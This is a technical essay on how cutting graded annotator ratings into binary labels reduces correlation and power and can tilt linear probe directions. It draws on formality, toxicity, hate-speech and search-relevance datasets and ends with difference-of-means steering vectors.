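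The problem had already affected experiments that sorted words into two groups. Pollock looked up the words from a range of studies that compared concrete with abstract words. Many of the "abstract" words came from the middle of the scale, and many raters had judged them concrete. Unambiguous abstract words are rare. Only 275 nouns that every rater knew had a mean of 2 or below and an SD of 1 or below, whereas 2,888 well-known nouns had means of at least 4 and SDs below 1. A probe trained on words above and below the midpoint could therefore learn to separate concrete words from disputed ones.

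Pollock found the same pattern in ratings of how easily a word calls up a mental image, and of how far people experience its referent through each of the five senses. He suspects that the wording of the question is the cause, since it makes little sense to call something half-touchable. In ratings of emotional valence, from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive), by contrast, some words had a mean near 5 and a low SD, so people agreed that they were neutral. Other words had a mean near the middle but a high SD. "Sushi" had a mean of 6.25 and an SD of 2.77, presumably because some people love it and others find it disgusting.

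Formality may behave more like valence than like concreteness, because people can easily imagine a half-formal email. Researchers could show annotators such an email as an example of a 3. Pollock considers doing the same for concreteness but cannot think of a good example for the middle of that scale.

### What to record beside the mean

It is better to keep the number of annotators who gave each answer than just the mean and SD. Pollock advises researchers to choose words whose SDs are as low as possible, but the SD is a crude summary. Five 2s and five 4s have a mean of 3 and an SD of 1, but so do six 3s with a single 1, 2, 4 and 5, even though nobody chose the middle in the first set and most people did in the second. Anyone can work out the mean, the SD and the share above any cut-off from the counts.

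For yes-or-no votes, the standard deviation adds no information beyond the vote share v, because it always equals √(v(1 − v)). The number of annotators matters more. If they are a random sample, a share of 0.5 has a standard error (typical sampling error) of 0.25 with four annotators and 0.05 with a hundred.

Even complete counts would not distinguish the half-formal email from the letter cut off after "Dear", since both received ten 3s. To distinguish them, the form needs a "cannot tell" option or a confidence question recorded separately from the ratings. The letter that opens with "hiya" needs a rating for each facet, such as vocabulary and manner of address. Keeping a code for each annotator also helps, because researchers can then match repeat ratings to the people who gave them and tell whether the split over the work message comes from two stable standards or from ten uncertain people.

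## What a cut-off removes from a graded rating

Researchers who have graded ratings often turn them into binary labels with a single cut-off. Suppose the mean formality ratings of a newsletter, a memo and a treaty are 2.9, 3.1 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. With a cut-off at 3, the newsletter and the memo get different labels although they are almost equally formal, and the memo and the treaty get the same label although the treaty is much more formal. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) describes the same effect in psychological test scores, which psychologists often split at the median into "high" and "low" groups. The practice is so common that statisticians have worked out what the split removes.

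### How much correlation is left

Researchers usually express this loss through the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Its square is the share of variance they have in common. Here, r is the correlation between the formality ratings of some texts and another quantity, such as a probe's score, and the two are assumed to be jointly normal. The ratings are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a text is labelled 1 if its rating z is above the cut-off c. In this section, p and q are the shares of texts on each side of the cut-off, and h is the height of the normal curve at c.

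The derivation takes three steps:

1. Since the mean of z is 0, the covariance between ratings and labels is the average of z times the label. Only texts above c contribute, and integrating z times the normal density from c upwards gives exactly h.
2. The standard deviation is 1 for the ratings and √(pq) for the labels, so their correlation is h/√(pq).
3. The probe's score, also rescaled, equals r times z plus noise that is independent of z. This noise has no correlation with the labels, so the score's correlation with them is smaller than r by the same factor.

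The result is

r(cut) = r · h/√(pq)

Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, derive the formula in this way for a median split and extend it to other cut-offs. The factor gets smaller as the split becomes more uneven:

| Split | h | Factor h/√(pq) | Share of r² that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.3989 | 0.798 | 64% |
| 70/30 | 0.3477 | 0.759 | 58% |
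| 80/20 | 0.2800 | 0.700 | 49% |
| 90/10 | 0.1755 | 0.585 | 34% |
| 95/5 | 0.1031 | 0.473 | 22% |

A median split is the best case, and it leaves only about 64 per cent of the shared variance. Vargha and colleagues calculate that moving the cut-off a quarter of a standard deviation from the median makes the correlation only about 1 per cent lower than a median split would, and moving it half a standard deviation makes it less than 5 per cent lower.

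A probe whose score followed the ratings perfectly would therefore correlate at 0.80 with labels from a median split and at 0.59 with labels from a 90/10 split. Its AUROC would be 1 in both cases, because every positive would outrank every negative. So comparing two probes by their correlations with binary labels can be misleading if one concept is common in the dataset and the other is rare.

Measuring accuracy involves splitting the probe's scores as well as the ratings. If both are split at the median, a correlation of r becomes (2/π)·arcsin(r), with the angle in radians, and the share of texts on matching sides is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A probe whose score correlates at 0.80 with the ratings would thus classify about 80 per cent of the texts correctly, and an accuracy of 90 per cent would take a correlation of about 0.95. A frequently cited textbook from 1940 instead applied the factor of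 0.798 twice, which gives 0.637r. Vargha and colleagues point out that this cannot be right, because two identical variables are still identical after the split and must still correlate at 1.

Real ratings are not exactly normal, but MacCallum and colleagues report that only extreme skewness or a similarly severe departure from normality would change these figures much. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a note for medical researchers, Altman and Royston (2006) say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups instead of two. For a normal variable, four equal-sized groups keep 86 per cent of the shared variance and five keep 90 per cent, if each group's code is its mean.

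### What happened in a sample of fifty

MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 observations from a simulated population in which two variables correlated at 0.40. The correlation in the sample was 0.30, with a p-value of 0.03, which is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. After they split one variable at its median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant, with a p-value of 0.15. Splitting both variables reduced the correlation to 0.06.

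The correlation in the sample fell slightly more than the formula predicts. In the population, a median split would reduce the correlation from 0.40 to 0.32, and the chance of detecting it with 50 observations from 84 to 63 per cent. Unsplit data would give the same 63 per cent chance with 32 observations, so the split reduces power as much as discarding 36 per cent of the sample.

A split can also raise the correlation in a particular sample by chance. When the true correlation was 0.30, this happened in 24 per cent of simulated samples of 50 and in 4 per cent of samples of 300. A better fit with binary labels than with ratings on a small dataset is therefore little evidence that the concept is binary.

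MacCallum and colleagues give another example, with two predictors of an outcome. Predictor A correlates with the outcome at 0.70, predictor B at 0.35, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.50. In a regression on 100 observations, A had a weight of 0.70 and B a weight of zero, because B is related to the outcome only through its overlap with A. When they split both predictors at their medians, B became statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.02, because splitting A removed some of its information and B supplies part of what was lost.

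Vargha and colleagues show that this false effect depends on splitting A. Their formulas use the partial correlation, which here is the correlation between B and the outcome after removing what A can explain. This correlation is zero for the original data and when only B is split, about 0.12 when both predictors are split, and about 0.17 when only A is split.

### The defence of the median split

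In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*, Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) argue that such warnings have gone too far. They simulated 375 combinations of sample size and correlations, with 10,000 samples of each, and split one of two predictors at the median. When the predictors were uncorrelated, the unsplit predictor's average weight was 0.299 with or without the split. When they correlated at 0.5, the split raised that weight from 0.199 to 0.242, which they call a modest increase. In a second simulation, the unsplit predictor was set by a coin toss, as in a randomised experiment, and the split produced no false effects.

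Iacobucci and colleagues conclude that a median split is as good as a continuous variable when the predictors are uncorrelated. They accept that the split reduces the chance of detecting a real effect, but recommend larger samples to compensate. They also think missed effects do little harm to science, because published research does not build on null results.

The same journal published two replies. McClelland, Lynch and colleagues (2015), in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology*, dispute the arguments and report technical errors in the simulations. Rucker, McShane and Preacher (2015), in *A Researcher's Guide to Regression, Discretization, and Median Splits of Continuous Variables*, recommend regression on the unsplit variable even where the assumptions of the defence hold, because it avoids many drawbacks. In a rejoinder, *The median split* (2015), Iacobucci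 and colleagues maintain that median splits are "perfectly acceptable" when the independent variables are uncorrelated.

A researcher can estimate the difference between a high and a low group with less random error by fitting a regression to the unsplit data, then multiplying the slope by the distance between the two groups' average scores. Gary McClelland describes this method in a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman published as *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea*. Some researchers split variables because a difference between groups is easy to explain, but with this method they can report the same difference without showing their audience the regression.

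Both sides accept that splitting ratings at a cut-off reduces statistical power, and they mainly disagree about how much that matters. Probing researchers can realistically compensate with larger samples when a language model can generate and label thousands of texts, but that is a poor reason to discard ratings already collected. Missed effects also matter more in probing than defenders of the split acknowledge, since researchers may take a probe's failure at some layer as evidence that the layer does not represent the concept.

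### Splitting the outcome instead

In most of these examples, the researchers split a predictor. A probe predicts the label from the activation, so a cut-off on the ratings splits the outcome and leaves the predictors, the entries of the activation, unchanged. Splitting the outcome lowers the correlation in the same way, because the correlation between two variables doesn't depend on which one is the predictor.

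Splitting the outcome does not create this false effect, because it shrinks the outcome's correlation with every predictor by the same factor. In the example with A and B, a median split of the outcome alone reduces A's correlation with it from 0.70 to 0.56 and B's from 0.35 to 0.28. B's correlation still equals A's multiplied by the 0.50 correlation between A and B (0.56 × 0.50 = 0.28), so B's weight is still zero. Vargha and colleagues confirm that when only the outcome is split, a partial correlation of zero stays at zero and the others shrink.

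The false effect can return if researchers use a binary label to control for another concept. Suppose someone wants a politeness probe that does not simply detect formality, so they divide the texts into a "formal" half and an "informal" half, each with equal numbers of polite and impolite texts. If polite texts tend to be more formal, the polite texts in each half will still be more formal on average than the impolite ones, and the probe can use formality to predict politeness. Altman and Royston warn of the same problem in medical studies that adjust for a confounding variable after splitting it into two categories.

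### Why the direction can survive

The argument about A and B also holds for thousands of predictors. Least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, computes the weights from the covariances among the entries of the activation and the covariance of each entry with the outcome. If the entries and the graded rating are jointly normal, applying a cut-off to the rating multiplies all the covariances with the outcome by the same positive number, so the weight vector may change length but keeps its direction.

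The statistician David Brillinger proved a more general result in 1982, which *Lifting high-dimensional nonlinear models with Gaussian regressors* (Thrampoulidis and Rawat, 2017) summarises. The outcome can be any function of a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, and least squares will still recover the weights up to a constant factor that depends on the function. A cut-off is one such function. The method fails if the factor is zero, which happens for functions that give the same output for high and low values. For example, a label for "unusual style" might be 1 for both very formal and very casual texts.

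Most probes use logistic regression rather than least squares. The result in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) covers any fitting method with a convex loss, including logistic regression, even if the assumed relationship between the weighted sum and the outcome is wrong. For binary outcomes, earlier proofs had not ruled out a zero or negative constant, and a negative constant would make the probe point towards informality. *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (Chang, Park and Yan, 2025) proves that the constant is positive.

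To state the conditions, let a be the activation, β the true weights, and suppose that a text gets a label of 1 when β·a plus some noise is above the cut-off. With enough data, logistic regression then recovers the direction of β if:

- the label depends on the activation only through β·a, and so does the distribution of the noise
- among texts with the same β·a, the average of each entry of the activation is a straight-line function of β·a
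- a finite set of weights fits best

The straight-line condition holds if the activations are Gaussian or, more generally, elliptical, meaning that their density is constant along ellipsoids. The last condition fails if some direction separates the two classes perfectly, because scaling up the weights then always improves the fit. Perfect separation is likely when a probe has thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, and it is one reason researchers penalize large weights.

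### The cost in precision

When the conditions hold, a probe trained on cut-off labels needs more examples than one trained on the graded ratings to find the direction equally well. *Sharp Asymptotics and Optimal Performance for Inference in Binary Models* (2020) suggests that, for Gaussian inputs, least squares performs on binary outcomes as it would on linear outcomes with a different scale and amount of noise.

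One can estimate the extra examples from the table above. If the activation explains a share R² of the variance in the ratings, the ratio of unexplained to explained variance is (1 − R²)/R². With labels, R² falls to kR², where k is the share of r² that remains, and the ratio becomes (1 − kR²)/(kR²). For least squares with Gaussian inputs and a large sample, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy of direction is proportional to this ratio. Dividing the ratio for labels by the ratio for ratings gives the following multiples:

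| R² for the ratings | 50/50 split | 80/20 split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 10.6 |

The top left entry is equivalent to the 36 per cent loss in MacCallum and colleagues, since 1/0.64 is about 1.6. The multiples grow with R² because ratings that the activation predicts well contain little noise, so most of the noise in the labels comes from the cut-off. Logistic regression does somewhat better than least squares when R² is high.

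Binary labels can still be the better choice if they are quick enough to collect. *Linear signal recovery from b-bit-quantized linear measurements* (Slawski and Li, 2016) studies how to divide a fixed number of bits among measurements of a Gaussian system. With a simple linear method, many one-bit measurements gave a more accurate direction than fewer, finer ones at any level of Gaussian noise. A rating on a four-point scale takes two bits, so binary labels may give the better direction if annotators can answer yes or no about two texts in the time they need to rate one. This doesn't help a researcher who already has the ratings, because converting them to binary labels saves no effort.

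### The loss of scale

Slawski and Li also explain why labels with a single cut-off do not determine the length of the weight vector. Suppose the cut-off is zero, and one group of annotators gives ratings that follow β·a with some noise, while another gives ratings that follow 2β·a with twice the noise. Each rating in the second group is double the corresponding rating in the first, so both fall on the same side of zero and get the same label. Hill and Slawski (2026), in *Linear Regression from 1-bit Quantized Data*, note that the standard estimate recovers only the ratio of the weights to the noise, even when the distribution of the noise is known.

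A probe trained on labels from more consistent annotators has a longer weight vector, so its scores for the same texts differ more. This matters when someone uses the scores to measure formality, because a gap of 2 on one probe may represent a smaller difference than a gap of 1 on another.

Two-valued labels lose the scale of the ratings when a fixed cut-off assigns them, but a suitable random rule can preserve it. Hill and Slawski use a rule that turns a number between 0 and 1 into a 1 with a probability equal to that number, and into a 0 otherwise. A text with a rescaled rating of 0.7 gets a 1 in 70 per cent of cases, so its label equals its rating on average. Least squares on these labels estimates the same weight vector as least squares on the ratings, including its length, but with more noise.

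The rule is equivalent to picking a new cut-off at random for each text, with every position on the scale equally likely. Annotators would produce the same effect if their personal cut-offs were spread evenly over the scale and a different, randomly chosen annotator labelled each text. Single votes from many annotators could then preserve more of the scale than a fixed cut-off on their mean rating.

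### How the direction can tilt

Activations may not meet the conditions for recovering the direction. If a text counts as formal only when its vocabulary and its manner of address are both formal, the label does not depend on a single weighted sum. The activations for a mixture of emails, news reports and contracts may form clusters, and the averages of their entries may not change along a straight line. Many image networks also replace negative numbers with zero after each layer, so many entries are exactly zero, which would not happen if they were Gaussian.

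In a small example of what can go wrong, five equally large groups of texts have formality ratings from 1 to 5, and each text's activation has only two entries, a₁ and a₂. The first, a₁, equals the rating. The second, a₂, is 1 for texts that use the stock phrases of treaties, which occur only in the most formal group, and 0 for all others. Least squares on the ratings gives a₁ a weight of 1 and a₂ a weight of 0, which is the correct direction.

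Now label the texts with ratings of 3 and above as formal. Least squares on these labels gives a₁ a weight of 0.4, a₂ a weight of −0.5, and a constant of −0.5:

| Rating | a₁ | a₂ | Label | Output of the probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The probe separates the two classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it ranks the most formal texts below those rated 4. The labels stop rising at 1 while a₁ keeps rising, so a weight of 0.4 on a₁ alone would give the most formal group an output of 1.5. A negative weight on a₂ corrects this. The example violates the straight-line condition because the average of a₂ is 0 in four groups and then jumps to 1. Steering towards formality with this probe would also wrongly push a₂ away from the language of treaties.

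Logistic regression would find the correct direction in this example, because a₁ alone separates the classes, but annotators' mistakes can tilt that direction. Suppose annotators label 5, 27, 73, 95 and 95 per cent of the texts in the five groups as formal, so even the clearest cases get the wrong label one time in 20. Logistic regression then gives a₁ a weight of about 2 and a₂ about −2, and the two most formal groups receive the same score.

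Chang and colleagues mention an earlier remedy, which weights each observation so that the weighted data look Gaussian. This requires estimating how densely the data fill the space around each point, and such estimates are unreliable when an activation has thousands of entries. Checking for a tilt is easier if the original ratings still exist. A researcher can train one probe on the ratings and another on the labels, measure the angle between their directions, and compare it with the angle between two probes trained on the same kind of label but different random halves of the data. Some studies split the ratings and discard the middle of the scale, a design that Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) call "extreme groups". This design needs a separate check because it also changes which texts the probe learns from.

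## How the place of the cut-off changes the labels

Moving a cut-off relabels only the items between its old and new positions, so the effect can be tiny. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty items in image collections, reports that shifting the cut-off for near-duplicates hardly changed how many images counted as near-duplicates, presumably because few pairs of images fall between clear duplicates and clear non-duplicates. Formality, toxicity and relevance to a topic have far more intermediate cases. Researchers have collected graded judgements of all three, which can be used to calculate how a different cut-off would change the labels.

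### Formality in four genres

Pavlick and Tetreault (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, studied 11,274 sentences from news articles, blogs, professional emails and the forum Yahoo Answers. Five annotators rated each sentence from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), and the sentence's score is the mean. The annotators got only a brief description of formal language and were encouraged to follow their instincts. In the table, ICC is the intraclass correlation, which here measures how reliable the mean of five ratings is. The last three columns are estimates that assume the scores in each genre are normally distributed.

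| Genre | Sentences | Mean (SD) | ICC | Share above −1 | Share above 0 | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 4,977 | −0.7 (1.3) | 0.79 | 59% | 30% | 10% |
| Blogs | 1,821 | 0.2 (1.1) | 0.58 | 86% | 57% | 23% |
| Emails | 1,701 | 0.5 (1.4) | 0.83 | 86% | 64% | 36% |
| News | 2,775 | 0.7 (0.86) | 0.39 | 98% | 79% | 36% |
| All | 11,274 | | | 77% | 51% | 22% |

On the same assumption, about 29 per cent of the sentences score within half a point of zero. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1 would also relabel about 29 per cent, and more than half of the formal sentences would become informal. Means of five ratings come in steps of 0.2, so roughly 6 per cent of sentences should score exactly 0, and their label depends on whether "formal" means "above 0" or "0 or above". One of them is "You should try herbal peppermint tea", which the annotators rated −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

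Sentences near the cut-off may also get a different label from a different panel of annotators. An ICC of 0.39 implies that if two panels of five rated the same news sentences and each panel's scores were split at their median, the labels would match for only about 63 per cent of the sentences. For emails the figure is about 81 per cent.

The cut-off also affects what a probe has to learn. With a cut-off at 0, a rule that labels every forum answer informal and everything else formal, regardless of wording, would be right about 70 per cent of the time. With a cut-off at −1, about 78 per cent of the informal sentences would be forum answers, where the clues to formality differ from those in news. When Pavlick and Tetreault gave their model only capitalisation, it kept 50 per cent of its full performance on forum answers and 37 per cent on news. With only the names of people, places and the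 like, it kept 14 per cent on forum answers and 72 per cent on news. A probe trained with a low cut-off may therefore mostly learn to recognise careless typing.

Researchers could set a separate cut-off for each genre, but then "formal" would mean "formal for a news article" or "formal for a forum". The news sentence "He bought and bought and never stopped" scored −2.2, although it has none of the misspellings or stray capitals found in the most informal forum answers.

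Pavlick and Tetreault trained their model on the mean scores, but needed cut-offs when they later used it to score posts in online debates. They counted posts above 0.25 as formal and posts below −0.25 as informal, and found that 91 per cent of users wrote both kinds. Since 80 per cent of the posts scored between −1 and 1, cut-offs at −1 and 1 would have left most posts in neither class and probably made the percentage of users who wrote both kinds much lower.

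### Toxicity as a vote share

Civil Comments is an archive of comments from news sites. Crowd workers saw each comment on its own and rated it "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses a common rule that labels a comment toxic if at least half of its raters chose one of the two toxic answers. This rule has two cut-offs. The first is on each rater's scale and counts "hard to say" as not toxic, and the second is on the share of raters who chose a toxic answer. Under this rule, 7.6 per cent of the paper's 1.25 million comments are labelled toxic.

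Most of the comments (66 per cent) have four raters, so their vote share can take only five values, and a cut-off of 0.6 has the same effect on them as one of 0.75. The treatment of ties matters more. If half of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, and four raters are chosen at random, the comment has a 69 per cent chance of getting a label of 1 when the rule is "at least half" (two or more votes), but only a 31 per cent chance when the rule is "more than half" (three or more).

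Yue and Vance measured how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it answers is toxic. With the usual labels, it was 2.39 times as likely. When they counted the 22 per cent of comments with the largest shares of toxic votes as toxic, the ratio fell to 1.60. Using one randomly chosen rater per comment gave 1.63. A researcher could therefore report from the same comments and votes that toxicity is strongly contagious or only moderately so.

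Other datasets use different rules to turn annotators' votes into labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that take a simple majority and 27 that bring in additional annotators, while some label a tie as positive or set a different threshold. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which describes safety classifiers for Polish, assigns a text to a category if at least 60 per cent of annotators did. The classifiers train on the vote shares, but the evaluation applies a cut-off of 0.5 to their predictions and 0.6 to the votes. A classifier that predicted every vote share perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on each text with a share from 0.5 to just under 0.6.

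### Hate speech and the severity of annotators

Annotators can agree on which of two comments is worse and still draw the line in different places. There are signs of this in HateXplain, where annotators labelled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), the annotators disagreed about 48.7 per cent of the 15,383 training posts. In 42.6 per cent of the disputed test posts, every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", as one would expect if they had different thresholds for severity. Merging these two categories into one positive class would hide the disagreement about such posts, while a cut-off between the categories would make their labels depend on which annotators were on the panel.

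Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, estimate each annotator's threshold and adjust for it. They had 11,143 annotators answer ten questions about comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, 50,070 comments in all. Each question has ordered answers, and the model assumes that

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

where p_k is the probability that the annotator picks answer k rather than any other. The comment's hate score is θ, and δ is the difficulty of the question, since fewer comments call for genocide than contain an insult. The annotator's severity is α, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k from the one below it. An annotator with a high α gives a higher answer only to a more hateful comment.

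On a yes-or-no question about a comment for which θ − δ − τ is zero, an annotator with α = −1 answers yes with a probability of 73 per cent, and one with α = 1 with a probability of 27 per cent. If a comment counts as hateful when at least two of four annotators answer yes, a panel whose members all have α = −1 will label this comment hateful 94 per cent of the time, and a panel whose members all have α = 1 will do so 29 per cent of the time.

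A comment may get low answers because it is mild or because the annotator is reluctant to give high ones. To separate these causes, Kennedy and colleagues had about four annotators review each comment, and six of the 26 comments each annotator saw came from a shared reference set. These overlaps link all the annotators, directly or through others, and the estimates of both θ and α reached a reliability of 94 per cent. The model assumes that severity shifts an annotator's threshold by the same amount for every comment, so it cannot represent someone who is stricter about slurs against one group than about slurs against another.

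Kennedy and colleagues score hate speech on a continuous scale, so a binary label needs a cut-off. They describe eight levels, from supportive speech (−2) through neutral speech (0), bias (1), hostility (2), dehumanisation (3) and violence (4) to genocide (5). Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) note in *Explain the Flag* that legal definitions often restrict hate speech to explicit incitement to violence. That would put the cut-off at about level 4. The United Nations definition that they adopt also covers pejorative and discriminatory language about a group, so its cut-off would be around level 1 or 2. A comment that calls immigrants cockroaches, at level 3, can therefore be hate speech in one dataset and not in another. Liartis and colleagues took tweets from existing hate-speech and offensive-language datasets but had to relabel 1,600 of them because the original labels did not always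 fit their definition.

### Documents that are barely about the topic

At TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, research groups test search systems on shared collections, and assessors label documents as relevant or not relevant to each topic. The cut-off is very low. A document needs only one sentence that bears on the request to count as relevant, as Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) explain in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*.

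Sormunen (2002), in *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC*, reports what happened when new judges reassessed documents for 38 TREC topics on a four-point scale. A marginally relevant document only points to the topic and adds nothing to the topic statement. A fairly relevant one adds something, and a highly relevant one covers the topic exhaustively. About half of the documents that the new judges considered relevant were only marginally so. A journal article by Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) gives the full counts:

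| New judgement | Originally relevant (2,772) | Originally irrelevant (2,965) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 25.0% | 93.8% |
| Marginally relevant | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Fairly relevant | 26.1% | 1.3% |
| Highly relevant | 12.7% | 0.4% |

The new judges rated 61 per cent of the documents with an original label of 1 as marginal or irrelevant, and they seem to have been somewhat stricter than the old judges. Of all 5,737 reassessed documents, 39 per cent are relevant if marginal ones count, 20 per cent if the cut-off is at "fairly relevant" and 6 per cent if it is at "highly relevant". These rates apply only to this pool, which includes only a small sample of the originally irrelevant documents. A probe for "about medicine" trained with the lowest cut-off would have to detect any mention of medicine, including a single sentence in the news item on hospital parking charges. With the highest cut-off,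 it would have to recognise a thorough treatment of the subject.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen also checked whether the cut-off changes which search system looks best. They compared five systems on 20 of the topics. To score a system, they added up the value of the documents in its ranked list, giving less credit to those further down, and divided by the best possible total.

| System | Score if all relevant documents count equally | Score if only highly relevant documents count |
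|---|---|---|
| A | 0.292 | 0.192 |
| B | 0.294 | 0.220 |
| C | 0.287 | 0.223 |
| D | 0.335 | 0.259 |
| E | 0.331 | 0.224 |

System C rises from last place to third, and D's narrow lead over E becomes a clear one. This is weak evidence, because none of the differences in either column was statistically significant, and when later documents received full credit, the order stayed the same apart from a tie. Voorhees (2001), in *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, likewise found that the relative performance of systems depended on which documents counted as relevant. She also warns that results based on highly relevant documents can be unstable because there are few of them. A high cut-off causes the same problem in probing. It leaves fewer positives to train and test on and, as the attenuation formula implies, lowers the correlation between probe scores and labels.

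Language models now make many of these judgements. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) finds that they rarely give an irrelevant passage the top score but often rate it as marginally or moderately relevant. A low cut-off counts these passages as relevant, so raising it removes most of the false positives. The models also overrated fewer passages when the researchers converted graded ratings to binary labels than when the models answered yes or no directly.

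### Why probes for the same concept disagree

Suppose two research groups train probes for formality on the same texts and ratings but with different cut-offs. If both probes have the same direction w, they differ only in the constant b, and changing b in one probe makes it match the other.

The directions can also differ. In the following example, the activation has two entries. The first, a₁, tracks correct spelling and punctuation, which improve up to a rating of 3 and then stay the same. The second, a₂, tracks elevated vocabulary, which appears only above a rating of 3.

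| Rating | a₁ | a₂ | Label with a low cut-off | Label with a high cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The rating always equals 1 + a₁ + a₂, so the correct direction gives both entries the same weight. Suppose a linear classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from both classes, as logistic regression nearly does here if the penalty on large weights is small. Such a classifier will use only a₁ with the low cut-off and only a₂ with the high one. Both probes classify their own training data perfectly, but their directions are at right angles. The low cut-off produces a spelling probe that gives the three most formal groups the same score, and the high cut-off produces a vocabulary probe that gives the three least formal groups the same score.

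Datasets that share a concept name usually differ in their texts, annotators and instructions as well as their cut-offs. A researcher can measure how much of a disagreement comes from the cut-off by applying both probes to the same texts and setting their cut-offs so that each labels the same share as positive. Yue and Vance made the same kind of comparison between crowd raters and Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They asked Haiku to rate comments from 0 to 100, then set the cut-off so that it labelled as many comments toxic as the crowd did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was still only 0.31. Some of the gap must be noise, since most comments had just four raters, but Haiku also tends to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. With its own cut-off, it flagged 12 per cent of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and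 51 per cent of those with four or more. For a single crowd rater, the figures were 6 and 10 per cent. A probe trained on Haiku's labels could learn to treat addressing someone directly as part of toxicity, and moving the cut-off would not correct that.

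## Concept directions built from clear extremes

A researcher can leave out the crowded middle of a scale to avoid having to choose a cut-off there. For formality, this means labeling only clearly formal and clearly informal texts and excluding a memo with a mean rating of 3.1. Researchers often compute concept directions from clear cases like these, and the simplest method, the difference in means, requires no training.

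### From contrast pairs to a direction

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied this method to behaviours such as a preference for immediate rewards. A typical prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, as options A and B. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The two copies form a contrast pair, and here they differ in a single letter. Computing a direction from n such pairs takes three steps:

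1. Run the network on both texts of a pair and record the activation at the same layer and position. Braun used layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, a language model from Meta, at the answer letter.
2. Subtract the activation of the negative text, a⁻, from that of the positive text, a⁺.
3. Average these differences over all the pairs, of which Braun used 250 per behaviour.

The result is

s = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

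where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the positive and negative texts. Braun then steered the network by adding s at the same layer.

Since s depends only on the two means, pairing the texts differently would give the same vector. Pairs are useful because whatever the two texts share cancels out. Suppose an activation has one entry for formality and one for legal content. A formal and a less formal letter about a lease have activations (5, 3) and (3, 3), and a formal and a less formal invitation to a picnic have (3, 0) and (1, 0). The difference in means is (2, 0), so the entry for legal content is zero.

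Selecting clear cases can undo this balance. The less formal lease letter and the formal invitation both have a formality of 3, so a filter for clear cases would remove them. The two remaining texts differ by 4 in formality and 3 in legal content, so legal content contributes almost as much to the direction as formality does. A filter should therefore keep or remove whole pairs.

Braun also gives a formula for the position of any activation a along the direction:

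κ = 2(a − μ)·s / (s·s)

where μ is the midpoint between the two means. A text at the positive mean gets a κ of 1, and one at the negative mean gets −1. A κ of 0 means that the activation is midway between the two averages, which need not make the text half-formal. As Braun notes, κ can serve as a measure of strength only if the network represents the concept along a single straight direction and further along it means more of the concept.

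### Clear cases of high stakes

The high-stakes dataset is a well-documented example of selecting clear cases. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes by gradient descent rather than computing a difference in means, but they built their training texts in pairs. They had GPT-4o describe one high-stakes and one low-stakes situation with the same subject area, kind of people and type of possible harm. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another teacher's students lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, in the same tone and style and at about the same length. These pairs are much less closely matched than Braun's because their texts differ in topic as well as stakes.

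The researchers then kept only the texts that GPT-4o confidently scored 1 to 3 or 8 to 10. GPT-4o had written one of the removed texts, a remark that admitting an error protects one's integrity, as a high-stakes example. The researchers filtered the outside test sets in the same way and balanced them so that half of the texts were high-stakes.

The probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.92 on these test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out texts that GPT-4o had written. The 0.92 figure is based only on texts scored 8 or more and texts scored 3 or less, so it would be the same however the probes ranked the texts in between.

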